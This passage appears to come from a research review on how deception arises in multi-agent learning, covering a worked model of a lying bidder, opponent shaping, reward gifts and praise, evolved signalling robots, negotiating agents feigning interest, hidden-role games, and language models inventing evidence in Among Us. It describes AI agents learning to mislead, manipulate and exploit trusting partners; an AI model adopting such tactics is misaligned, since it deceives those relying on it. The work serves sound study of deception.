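The bidder discovers that lying can raise its reward through exploration, which means trying actions at random. If $b$ were exactly zero, the gradient would also be zero, however much reward a lie might bring. Luck also matters when the algorithm updates after every round. With a 5% lying rate and a step size of 0.1, one lie that escapes a check gives a reward of 10 and raises the rate to 12%. A lie that fails a check gives a reward of −20 and cuts the rate to 0.8%, from which it recovers slowly. Two training runs with identical settings can therefore look very different for a long time, so comparing incentives requires many runs of each.

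Exploration affects the receiver too. Calvano and colleagues found that it can lead to exaggeration even when sender and receiver have exactly the same interests. Because the sender sometimes picks messages at random, the receiver acts closer to the average case than each message suggests, so the sender does better by overstating. None of their simulations with shared interests reached full honesty, although even the least informative outcome achieved 98% of the possible benefit. The exaggeration does little harm here because the receiver has learned to interpret it.

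In the same model, useful communication can develop even if the agents ignore the channel at first, a situation that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* matches with a babbling equilibrium. If a message happens to be slightly more common in one situation, the receiver adjusts its action a little, both players gain, and learning strengthens the link between the message and the situation. A dishonest sender could later exploit a reliable code of this kind, though the result for shared interests doesn't show that this happens.

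If the client learns slowly, the lying rate can rise far above 3/7. Suppose both players use the weights described above with a step size of 0.1, and start training with 5% lying and 95% hiring. After just under 300 average updates, the bidder lies more than 99% of the time, while the client still hires over 90% of claimants. This is partly because the client has less at stake in each round, which makes its gradient smaller. A client that can't adapt at all is even worse off. For example, if it has to fill a quota and can never reduce its hiring probability below 2/7, nothing stops the bidder's lying rate from approaching 100%.

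The lying may also outlast the conditions that produced it. Suppose the client stops hiring claimants once the bidder lies 99% of the time. The gradient is then only −0.02, because the bidder hardly ever tries honesty. With the same step size, the lying rate takes about 550 average updates to fall to 3/7. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identifies this weakness of standard policy gradients in changing environments and proposes an update that leaves out the factor responsible, here $b(1-b)$. The same fall would then take about 25 updates, but the bidder would also learn to lie faster when the client was trusting.

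In self-play, the same network can act as both bidder and client, so each new lie also gives it practice at recognising that lie. This should keep the receiver from falling far behind, but only on deceptions the network has produced itself. In *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of manipulation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, Chelărescu (2021) argues that an agent trained this way would respond well to deception only if self-play had recreated it perfectly. The review also cites work by Hu and co-authors, in which agents trained by self-play developed conventions that failed with unfamiliar partners. A client that has learned to resist its own copies' lies might therefore still be easy for other agents to fool.

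Relative rewards make a lie more valuable by counting the victim's loss as the liar's gain. If the bidder's reward is its own payoff minus the client's, a successful lie earns 8 instead of 7, because the client loses 1. Against a trusting client, the gradient rises from $5b(1-b)$ to $6b(1-b)$, and lying raises the bidder's expected reward whenever the client hires more than a quarter of claimants. The balance point still has 3/7 of unskilled bidders lying, but lying grows faster and trust is lower. If both players always receive the same reward, the cycling described by Singh and colleagues can't occur.

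### Opponent shaping

The learners so far treat each other as part of the scenery. They respond to what a co-player does now and take no account of how their own behaviour will change what it learns. Opponent shaping takes this into account. In the original method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), Foerster and colleagues have agent 1 maximise the reward it would get after agent 2's next update. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two agents' expected rewards and $\eta$ is the size of the step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take, agent 1 follows

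$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second measures how agent 1's behaviour changes what agent 2 is about to learn, and weights that change by its value to agent 1.

In the bidder example, if both players adjust their probabilities directly, the bidder's gradient becomes

$$7h-2-4.9\,\eta\,b$$

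The last term discourages lying, because each lie teaches the client to hire fewer claimants. With $\eta=1$ and a client that learns in the ordinary way, the cycling dies out. The bidder ends up lying at the same rate as before, 3/7, but the client hires 59% of claimants instead of 29%, and the bidder earns 2.9 instead of 2. If $\eta$ is about 2.4, the client hires every claimant, which is the outcome the bidder could have reached by publicly committing to a rule. The shaping bidder still lies, but it limits its lies so that its claims remain worth believing, and the client's average payoff stays at zero.

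If the bidder instead anticipates its co-player's update without trying to influence it, the bidder's extra term becomes $7\eta(0.3-0.7b)$. This term damps the cycle, and because it is zero at $b=3/7$, it doesn't move the equilibrium. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports a proof that this simpler look-ahead method converges to an equilibrium in games with two players and two actions if the learning rates are small enough.

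Shaping can also benefit both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Foerster and colleagues used a repeated version in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives each −2. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged about −2. Pairs of LOLA agents came close to −1, usually by learning tit-for-tat, where a player cooperates if the other cooperated in the previous round. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent received −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54, which is still better than the ordinary learner would have done against another ordinary learner.

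The original method, LOLA, assumes that the co-player doesn't shape in return, and it can fail badly when the co-player does. If the bidder and the client both use LOLA with $\eta=1$, the bidder stops lying, but the client hires only 6% of claimants because it expects any more hiring to encourage lies, even though it would be better off hiring them all. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA can move agents away from points where both would otherwise have stopped, and adjusts the strength of the shaping term to prevent this. *COLA* (2022) removes LOLA's inconsistent assumption about the co-player, which it calls "arrogant". Other successors keep the basic idea but change what the agent has to know or calculate. For instance, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) explains that LOQA influences the co-player's estimates of each action's value. Advantage Alignment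 reduces the method to a simpler form that later researchers applied to language models.

LOLA looks only one update ahead. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) aims to influence the co-player's whole course of learning, so an agent can accept a loss now for a larger effect later. In principle, such an agent could be honest for many rounds to build trust and then exploit it, but this is a conjecture. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on choices such as cooperating and collecting coins, with no messages that could be true or false.

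### Rewards that agents send each other

An agent can influence a co-player's learning more directly if it can add to the co-player's reward. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a second function that sets how much reward to send to the others. In one of their games, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent takes a penalty of 1 to pull a lever. Agents don't pull the lever unless another agent sends them enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

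Ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at discovering when to give such rewards. The giver loses reward at once, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after later updates, often in another episode. Yang and colleagues therefore let the recipient learn from the reward and play again, then adjusted the function that sets these rewards according to how the giver's own reward changed. With two agents, this reliably produced nearly the best possible total reward. Adding a "give reward" action to a standard algorithm succeeded only in some runs.

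The payments helped both sides when everyone could make them. When only one player in the prisoner's dilemma could make them, that player defected and paid the other, an ordinary learner, to cooperate. Cooperating against a defector earns the ordinary learner 1 less per round than defecting, so a payment slightly above 1 is enough in principle. The payer gains 2 from the other's cooperation and keeps almost half of it, while the recipient ends up about where mutual defection would have left it. This is a kind of exploitation, but the recipient has no false belief about what it will be paid. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing the mechanism, and note that recipients in their system can't refuse a payment.

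Chelărescu's review uses "social learning" for methods that let agents reshape each other's rewards. Chelărescu argues that these methods create new opportunities for manipulation because an agent may learn a policy that serves someone else. The main example is Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples that grow back faster when more are left nearby. An agent that could give unlimited rewards might use them to get the others to explore less, and then keep most of the apples for itself. No experiment tested this. Chelărescu infers the danger from studies of cooperation, most of which used groups of similar agents.

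Such gifts of reward could deceive an agent by leaving it with a false estimate after they stop. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 3 for exploring and 1 for staying put. A gift of more than 2 for staying put reverses the gradient, and the agent gradually stops exploring. While the gifts continue, its estimate that staying put is better is correct. If they stop when the agent explores only 1% of the time, the estimate becomes false, but the agent is slow to discover this because it rarely explores. At a step size of 0.1, it takes about 540 average updates without any further gifts before the agent explores half the time again.

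Chelărescu doesn't discuss praise, but praise can work in the same way if a co-player's reward includes it. Suppose an allocator's reward includes approval from other agents. One agent's project is worth 4 to the allocator and another's is worth 5, but the first agent responds to funding with praise that adds 1.5. The allocator's updates then favour the worse project, whether or not the praise is accurate. If the allocator's reward didn't include approval, the praise would be a message like any other and would add no reward itself.

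Praise also differs from a gift in that it may not reduce the sender's own reward. Chelărescu describes work by Lupu and Precup in which gifts were most successful when they came out of the giver's own reward, and the researchers suggested that this taught agents restraint. An agent that can praise without limit doesn't have this incentive to hold back.

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest another way that agents could be rewarded for impression management. In a game where some agents clean a river so that others can harvest apples, a harvester initially gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste. Late in training it also rewarded missed shots, probably because its usual partner no longer missed. A new partner could have earned rewards by appearing to clean without removing any waste.

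### Predictions that experiments can test

The gradients and balance points follow algebraically from the payoffs. How far they apply to agents with large networks and many possible messages has to be tested empirically, and some predictions are specific enough that tests could prove them wrong.

The clearest prediction is that slower-learning clients should face higher peaks of lying if researchers keep the bidder's reward fixed and vary only how fast the client learns. Lying should stay near 43% with a client that adapts at once and approach 100% with a client frozen in its trusting state. If the peaks didn't depend on the client's speed, something other than this feedback would have to explain the lying.

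A bidder that shapes the client by anticipating its learning should keep the client's trust high while still lying some of the time, whereas an ordinary bidder should make that trust rise and fall. Both kinds of bidder lie at the same average rate in the example, so to tell them apart researchers would need to record how often the client hires as well as how often the bidder lies.

For flattery, the timing of the reward should matter most. An ordinary learner should learn easily to praise an allocator that already responds to praise, because the reward arrives within the same episode. It should struggle to teach an unresponsive allocator to respond to praise, because that reward comes only after the allocator's own updates. An agent that accounts for the allocator's learning should be able to do both. An experiment could test this by pairing each type of learner with each type of allocator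 and controlling how accurate the praise is.

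## Experiments with evolved robots and small neural networks

The bidder and the client had one weight each. Agents that have more weights and must move around and find things out for themselves might behave differently. The clearest tests use agents whose controllers start out random. These agents begin with no habit of misleading others, so any such habit they develop comes from something in the experiment.

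### Robots that compete for food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put ten robots at a time in a three-metre-wide square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light that robots could see from anywhere, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a ring of blue light, visible to the other robots, without losing points. Only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its own place.

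Each robot's controller was a network with ten inputs and three outputs. The inputs registered contact with food or poison and the amount of red and blue light in four directions. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks and the third switched the blue light on or off. The robot's genome stored the strength of each of the network's 30 connections in eight bits. In every generation, 1,000 robots foraged in 100 colonies, and a fifth of them became parents of the next generation. Their genomes were recombined in pairs, and each bit then had a 1% chance of mutating. The experiment ran for 500 generations in a simulator that modelled the physics of a real robot. Real robots carrying an evolved genome later behaved in the same way.

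The researchers varied the relatedness of the robots and the level of selection. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Under individual selection, the 200 robots with the highest scores became parents. Under colony selection, all the robots in the 20 best colonies became parents, regardless of their individual scores. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times from new random genomes, and ran it again with the blue lights disabled.

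Clones under colony selection developed two codes. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The food code worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197, but populations that had settled on the poison code didn't switch during the last 200 generations. Both codes are honest, but a robot moved from a food-signalling population to a poison-signalling one would drive towards the poison, because it would still approach blue light.

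Unrelated robots under individual selection instead tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations, and in 17 of them robots still drove towards blue light. These colonies scored lower than colonies whose lights didn't work, whereas working lights raised the score in the other three combinations of relatedness and selection level.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots followed misleading lights because their attraction to blue light evolved before the deception did. Early on, robots switched their lights on and off at random, and because successful robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food sooner. Once most robots did so, a robot could reduce competition at the food by lighting up somewhere else. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as this explanation predicts.

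The experiment passes the first of the three checks, since the robots began with random behaviour and the misleading signals appeared during selection. It passes the second because the other three combinations used the same arena, controller and number of generations, and changed only how much a robot benefited when its neighbours went hungry. It doesn't pass the third, because no robot met robots from a separately evolved population.

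### How selection suppresses information

In a second experiment, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied the misleading case more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again used groups of ten unrelated robots under individual selection, with a slightly larger genome of 33 genes, to find out how much a robot could learn about the food from the blue light around it.

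To measure this, they ranked the four quadrants of a robot's view from the most blue light to the least, and recorded the share of time $p_q$ that the food lay in the quadrant with rank $q$. The information in the light is then

$$I=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q\ln p_q$$

where $H_{\max}=\ln 4$ is the value of $H$ when the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant. If the light carries no information, $I$ is 0, and if the food is always in the quadrant with the same rank, $I$ is 1. This measures how predictable the light is and says nothing about honesty. If the food always lay in the darkest quadrant, $I$ would also be 1, and a robot that avoided blue light would do well. The researchers therefore also tested whether each robot approached or avoided a stationary robot that was emitting blue light.

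In one version, the researchers forced the robots to emit light at random half the time. As the robots got better at finding food, their light gave more information about where the food was, and they became attracted to blue light. In the other version, light emission could evolve. Information also rose at first, reaching 0.12 in generation 16. If the other three quadrants were equally likely, that would mean the food lay in the brightest quadrant about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Information then fell steeply until about generation 46. From generation 52 onwards, robots were less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison.

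The information in the light never fell to zero, though, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. When the light is informative, many robots follow it, and a robot that lights up near food puts itself at a large disadvantage. As the light becomes less informative, fewer robots follow it, so the disadvantage shrinks and selection against lighting up weakens. Eventually, random mutations restore the behaviour as fast as selection removes it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

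The bidder example had a similar feedback, because lying was rewarded only while the client was trusting. The bidder's incentive to lie reversed when trust fell, which made the lying rate cycle, whereas the robots' incentive only faded, so their behaviour settled. Averaging the results would also hide the difference between the silent majority and the minority that kept signalling, which is a reason to test many agents from a population and not just the best one.

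The 2009 robots mostly hid information, which is closer to selective disclosure than to lying. Whether they also misled other robots depends on how their signals affected the robots that saw them. The same researchers tested this a year later by evolving robots that couldn't see the blue signal light. Among unrelated robots, those that could see the light scored lower than those that couldn't.

The 2009 study passes the first check because it measured light emission in every generation. It nearly passes the second, but its random-light version removed the robots' control over the light without changing the reward. That version shows that information falls only when robots can change their signals, so the evidence on the reward's role comes from the 2007 comparison. Like the earlier study, it never tested the robots with unfamiliar robots.

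### Whether group selection favours honesty

These results bear on a claim in Richard Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* that multi-agent training is among the most dangerous ways to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), since competition with other people plausibly drove the development of deception and manipulation in humans. In the comments, one reader objected that honesty arose that way too. Another replied that honesty evolved because groups benefited from it, and that deception would probably win by default among AI systems because nothing selects between groups of them. The first reader thought that multi-agent training might include some group selection.

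The robot experiments support both readers' expectations, under different conditions. Deception evolved when the robots were unrelated and selected individually, which matches the second reader's default. When Floreano and colleagues selected whole colonies of unrelated robots, useful signals evolved, as the first reader expected. A robot's chance of becoming a parent then depended only on its colony's average score, so giving up its place at the food did not reduce that chance, but misleading the other nine robots did.

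Colony selection alone was less effective at producing useful signals than colony selection combined with relatedness. Among robots that used the poison code under colony selection, clones lit up 82% of the time that they detected poison, while unrelated robots did so only 24% of the time. Colony selection wasn't necessary for useful signals, because clones developed them under individual selection too.

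*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) varied only relatedness and always selected individuals. Robots were placed in groups of eight, and clones were mixed with other robots to give five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each level. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliable their signals became (a correlation of 0.58), and the higher they scored. When the robots were blind to blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to their scores, so the signals were responsible for the effect. How often robots lit up had no significant correlation with relatedness, so counting signals would not have revealed the change in reliability.

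Biologists call the mechanism kin selection. If a behaviour costs the individual $C$ and brings benefits $B$ to others that share its genes with probability $r$, it tends to spread when

$$rB>C$$

A commenter quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who imagined a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of death. A sibling has a 0.5 probability of carrying the gene, so rescuing a sibling saves, on average, five copies for every one lost. Rescuing a first cousin saves only 1.25 copies for every one lost, and rescuing a first cousin once removed loses more copies than it saves.

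The same inequality limits how far relatedness can favour honesty. A misleading signal that gains the sender $G$ and harms the receiver by $H$ still spreads if $G>rH$. With a trusting client and a checking rate of one in ten, the unskilled bidder gains 5 by lying, while the client loses 1. Lying would therefore spread even if bidder and client were clones ($r=1$). Relatedness favoured honesty in the arena because a robot that hid the food harmed the others more than it benefited itself.

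Self-play agents resemble clones because they are copies of each other, but whether this favours honesty depends on the algorithm. Evolution keeps or discards a whole genome according to how its carriers score, so when a genome makes one clone mislead another, both the gain and the loss count towards its survival. Under the policy gradient described earlier, only the sender's reward reinforces its message, and the receiver's loss affects only the update to the receiver's action. A lie that raises the sender's reward therefore becomes more common, even though it lowers the reward of a copy with the same weights. To reproduce the effect of colony selection, researchers would have to reward each message according to how much it benefits the whole group.

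Another question in the comments is whether AI systems that evolved to be honest with each other would also be honest with people. The robot experiments didn't test this, because colonies never met. A colony that had to compete with another for food might well stay honest among its own members and mislead its rival, since selection would reward both.

This line of work continued with *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), in which simulated robots have a dedicated channel for telling others about food. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) describes swarms whose robots learn from one another, and in which a robot can reduce its own chances of survival by helping those it shares information with. According to that article, a swarm performs better at the designer's task the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's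 welfare. The 2007 result is an early example of this pattern.

### Negotiators that pretend to want something

*Deal or No Deal?*, a 2017 Facebook AI Research study by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, made an influential early claim that agents had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive in ordinary language.

Two agents had to divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own value for each type of item, with all the items together worth 10, and couldn't see the other's values. If the two named different final deals, or made no deal, both scored 0. The researchers first trained a network to imitate people, using 5,808 negotiations between crowdworkers. They then used REINFORCE to train it to score higher against a copy of the imitation network. They kept the copy's weights fixed because updating both networks had made the conversations drift away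 from human language.

The imitation network scored 5.4 against itself. After reinforcement learning, the network averaged 7.1 and its partner's average fell to 4.2. Lewis and colleagues also tried a planning method called rollouts. For each message, the network wrote ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each one, and sent the candidate with the highest average reward. With both reinforcement learning and rollouts, the network scored 8.3.

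The researchers found negotiations in which the agent showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to it and later gave it up as a "compromise". Suppose there are three balls, two hats and a book, and the agent values each ball at 3, the book at 1 and the hats at 0. It opens by asking for the hats and the balls. When the other side objects, it gives up the hats in return for all three balls and ends up with 9 out of 10. The concession looks generous, but the agent loses nothing by it. The agent misrepresents its preferences, which is also a simple form of impression management. None of the experiments with small networks comes closer to flattery.

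Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. Their evidence is weaker than that claim, because they give individual examples but don't compare how often the agent feigned interest before and after reinforcement learning. The study therefore doesn't pass the first check. The network had already learned from people bargaining for points, some of whom may have feigned interest too, although the researchers describe the crowdworkers as generally honest. A network that plans ahead using rollouts can also choose a deceptive message because the simulated conversation goes well, even if training never made that message more likely.

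The study has no control for the second check, such as an agent that negotiates with a partner who can see its values. For the third, the agents negotiated with people who believed they were dealing with other people. The version with reinforcement learning alone averaged 4.3 points to the humans' 5.0, below the imitation network's 4.7. The version that also used rollouts scored slightly higher than its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but reached a deal in only 57% of negotiations, compared with 76.5% for the imitation network. Much of what the agent had learned was therefore specific to a partner that never adapted. These figures don't show whether the feigned interest fooled people.

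The network was tiny by later standards, with at most 256 units per layer. The experiment is best read as showing that such tactics can appear in a system trained only for its score. In later experiments with much larger language models, researchers could count misleading messages before and after training.

### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) ran a more controlled experiment in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that moved around a grid. In two tasks, six agents earned reward for covering squares that no agent had visited. In a third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way. Each agent saw only its surroundings. It turned what it saw into a list of numbers and sent the list to any agents within range, which combined it with their own observations and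 passed it on.

The researchers first trained a fully cooperative team by reinforcing each action according to its effect on everyone's reward. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained only the newcomer. In a third stage, the team could learn again. The table gives the average reward in each case, with the team's figures averaged per agent.

| Task | Agent | Newcomer can't send messages | Newcomer can send messages | After the team retrains |
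|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Newcomer | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Team | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage of one side | Newcomer | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Team | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | Newcomer | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Team | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Without messages, the selfish newcomer earned less than the average team member in every task. With messages, its reward rose by between 112% and 229%. In the coverage tasks, almost all of this gain came at the team's expense. The six agents' total reward was 339 without the newcomer's messages and 332 with them in the first task, and 265 in both cases in the second. The total fell much more in the task with goals, where the newcomer gained about 20 points and the other 15 agents lost almost 290 between them.

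A higher reward doesn't show that the messages were false, so Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct what an agent had seen, using the message it sent. The reconstructions were accurate for the cooperative agents and much poorer for the newcomer. The newcomer could simply have been using a different code, but the receivers hadn't changed, so they still interpreted its messages as they had learned to interpret those of honest teammates. The researchers also examined the receivers' estimates of which areas were already covered and found that the newcomer's messages had made these estimates wrong. This is unusually direct evidence of a false belief, in the functional sense.

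The newcomer had an advantage that most agents wouldn't have. Its weights $\theta^n$ followed the gradient

$$g^n=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta^n}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\,A^n\right]$$

where $\pi^j(a^j\mid z)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes its action, given everyone's observations $z$, and $A^n$ measures how much better than expected things went for the newcomer. The sum includes the other agents' actions. Training therefore calculated, through the receivers' own networks, exactly how a small change in a message would alter what each of them did next. An ordinary learner has to discover this by trial and error, as the bidder did. The experiment shows what a well-informed sender can learn, and it may overstate how easily misleading messages appear in less generous conditions.

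The cooperative agents provide the baseline for the first check, because they had the same architecture and task and their messages were accurate. For the second check, the researchers trained an agent in an arena with a physical barrier, so that the newcomer and the team weren't competing for the same squares. Being able to send messages then made no difference to the rewards. This is a good control because it leaves the communication channel in place. The fixed team meets half of the third check by holding the receivers constant, but the newcomer never faced a team it hadn't trained with.

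When the team retrained, the newcomer's advantage disappeared, and it ended up worse off than an agent that couldn't send messages. This fits the prediction that receivers that can't adapt are the most exposed to deception. Blumenkamp and Prorok left simultaneous training to future work, so the experiment doesn't test the other prediction, that lying and trust will cycle when both sides learn at once.

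Agents can mislead others without a channel for messages. The profit-driven trading agent of Shearer and co-authors (2023), mentioned earlier, did so by manipulating a financial benchmark. To see how this might be profitable, suppose a trader holds a contract that pays 100 for every point the benchmark rises. If overpaying for some shares costs 40 and raises the benchmark by one point, the trader makes 60, and anyone who relies on the benchmark gets a false picture of prices. Hammond and colleagues report the result without a comparison from before training, a control trader or unfamiliar opponents, so on their account it passes none of the three checks. It does extend the finding to a setting where an agent misleads others through ordinary actions.

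### Hidden roles

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Among Us, players can also mislead each other through their actions. A few players secretly work against the others, who have to identify them. If training tends to produce deception wherever it would help, it should do so in these games.

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser built a hidden role game called Rescue the General for their paper *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022). Four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find the general and shoot him. One green soldier only has to harvest trees. Soldiers can only move and shoot, and only the red one can see which team the others belong to. Red gets 10 points if the general dies, −10 if blue rescues him and 5 if time runs out.

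In half of the training runs, the researchers added a reward that they call Bayesian belief manipulation. Suppose a blue soldier watches a red one take action $a$. Blue's belief that the soldier is red is then multiplied by

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a\mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a\mid h)\,P(z)}$$

Here $P(z)$ is the probability blue assigned to each role $z$ before the action, and $\pi_z(a\mid h)$ is the chance that a soldier in that role would take action $a$ after history $h$. Red can't observe any of this, so a separate part of its network estimates what blue thinks, including what blue thinks red has seen. Red's extra reward is $-\log\rho$, which is positive when the action makes it look less red.

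For example, say blue thinks there is a 20% chance that the soldier is red. If red soldiers would take the action 60% of the time and others 10% of the time, then $\rho=0.6/0.2=3$. Blue's belief rises to 60%, and red's bonus is −1.1. If red soldiers would take the action 10% of the time and others 60%, then $\rho=0.1/0.5=0.2$, blue's belief falls to 4%, and the bonus is 1.6. If blue is already certain that the soldier is red, $\rho$ is 1 whatever red does, so red gets no bonus for trying to fool blue.

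This formula rewards the agent for deceiving, so red soldiers with the bonus are doing what they were trained to do when they mislead blue ones. The result shows that reinforcement learning can optimise for deception when someone rewards it, but not that deception emerges by itself.

The runs without the bonus are more informative on that point, and in those runs red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be worth less to red than they expected, or that a strategy that is both deceptive and effective may be hard to find. The second explanation would fit the earlier point about exploration, because a red soldier has to act like a blue or green one for many steps before it gains anything, while the bidder could lie with a single action. The small benefit of the bonus gives some support to the first explanation. With the bonus, red's average score rose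 from −8.7 to −7.2, which would mean winning about 14% of games instead of 6% if no games ran out of time.

The effect on blue's beliefs is also uncertain, because each group had only four runs. Blue gave an average probability of 0.617 to each player's true role against red soldiers with the bonus, and 0.707 against red soldiers without it. The researchers calculate that a player who knew only the size of each team would score 0.659, and conclude that the deceptive soldiers left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. But the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.54 to 0.70 and 0.64 to 0.78, overlap, and both include 0.659.

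More surprisingly, green behaved honestly at first but became steadily more deceptive about its role, even though it had no bonus and no stake in the general. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to imitate green, so blue became hostile to anyone who looked green, and green survived by looking like something else. If they are right, training selected for deception that no one had rewarded directly, because blue's suspicion made it dangerous for green to be honest. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by preventing blue from shooting green.

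The study passes the first check for both red and green because the researchers took regular measurements during training. For red it also passes the second, since the runs differed only in the bonus, although this comparison isolates the effect of an explicit reward for deceiving. The study has no such control for green. The result on the third check is mixed, because the researchers compared scores using opponents from all eight runs, including unfamiliar ones, but took the figures for blue's beliefs from training, where red faced only the blue soldiers it had learned alongside.

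*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) used a similar game without any reward for deceiving. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship, and one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Everyone moves to a room to vote if another crewmate sees a freezing, or after 200 steps without a vote. A player who gets at least half of the votes is out of the game. Each player on the winning side gets 4 points and each player on the losing side gets −4, with smaller rewards for actions such as collecting fuel or freezing a crewmate. In each of ten runs, the same five agents trained together for a billion steps.

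In five of the ten runs, the impostor usually won by freezing the crewmates. In three the crewmates won by voting the impostor out, and in two by finishing their task. Impostors in some runs learned to freeze only crewmates who were alone, which concealed their role and avoided the vote that a witness triggers under the rules. This concealment may have left the crewmates uncertain without making them believe anything false.

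The agents' networks had an extra training signal for guessing who the impostor was. In the runs that the crewmates won, these guesses improved early in training, but by the end they were no better than in the other runs. Kopparapu and colleagues presume that the impostor had improved too. It may have become harder to recognise, but they measured who won and how well crewmates guessed, not how often an impostor misled anyone.

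When the researchers trained standard agents without the extra signal or the other aids to learning, the impostor came to dominate in all ten runs, compared with five out of ten with these aids. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty. This fits the prediction that receivers that learn faster are harder to exploit, although the aids changed more than the speed of learning.

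*Hidden Agenda* therefore avoids the main problem with the bonus in Rescue the General, but it measures deception much less directly. Because the researchers saved versions of the agents throughout training, it passes the first check, but only for winning and concealment. It has no control in which hiding brings no benefit, and each impostor played only against the four crewmates it had trained with. The crewmates could communicate only by voting. Researchers have since run social deduction games with language models, which can make accusations and denials in words.

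## Experiments that train language models in competition

Unlike the robots in the arena, which could only switch a light on or off, a language model can accuse, deny, boast and praise before any competitive training begins. Its deception is therefore easier to recognise but harder to trace to the training, because the model may have misled others just as often beforehand. This makes comparing behaviour before and after training even more important than it was for the robots, and the studies vary considerably in how well they do this.

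### Accusations and invented evidence

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a text version of Among Us. One impostor tries to kill four crewmates while they move between rooms and complete tasks. When a crewmate reports a body, the surviving players each speak twice, in a sentence of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and then vote on whom to eject. All players started from RWKV, an open language model with 1.5 billion weights.

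Winning or losing says little about whether a particular sentence helped, so the researchers also rewarded each message for its effect on the crewmates' beliefs. Between messages, the game asks every surviving crewmate how it would vote. If $p_t^k$ is the probability that crewmate $k$ gives to the true impostor at time $t$, and $t'$ is the time of the previous poll, a crewmate's reward for speaking is

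$$r_t=B_t-B_{t'},\qquad B_t=\sum_k p_t^k$$

Impostors receive the same quantity with the sign reversed. Suppose three surviving crewmates assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the true impostor, for a total of 1.2. The impostor blames somebody else, and the probabilities fall to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 0.7. The impostor therefore receives 0.5. Like the bonus in Rescue the General, this directly rewards the agent for making others' beliefs less accurate.

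Crewmates and impostors trained in turns against earlier versions of each other. The trained impostors responded to accusations by accusing another crewmate, and they copied the way crewmates talked. Crewmates who had not seen the killing tended to support what other players claimed, so they sometimes helped the impostor. But crewmates also had a separate training signal for identifying the impostor, and they still won 51% to 56% of games against impostors trained to beat them. These win rates settled after a few rounds of training and did not cycle. This is only weak evidence against the cycling predicted for the bidder and the client, because Sarkar and colleagues tracked wins and not how often the impostor lied.

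More surprisingly, the crewmates also sometimes made up evidence, even though their reward for speaking rose only when the others' beliefs became more accurate. In one published game, a crewmate claimed that Red had killed Blue, who was alive and taking part in the discussion. Red was in fact the impostor, and the others voted Red out. The reward depended on the conclusion that listeners reached, so false evidence for a true conclusion was rewarded as much as real evidence. An agent can therefore learn to misrepresent what it saw even when it shares its listeners' interests.

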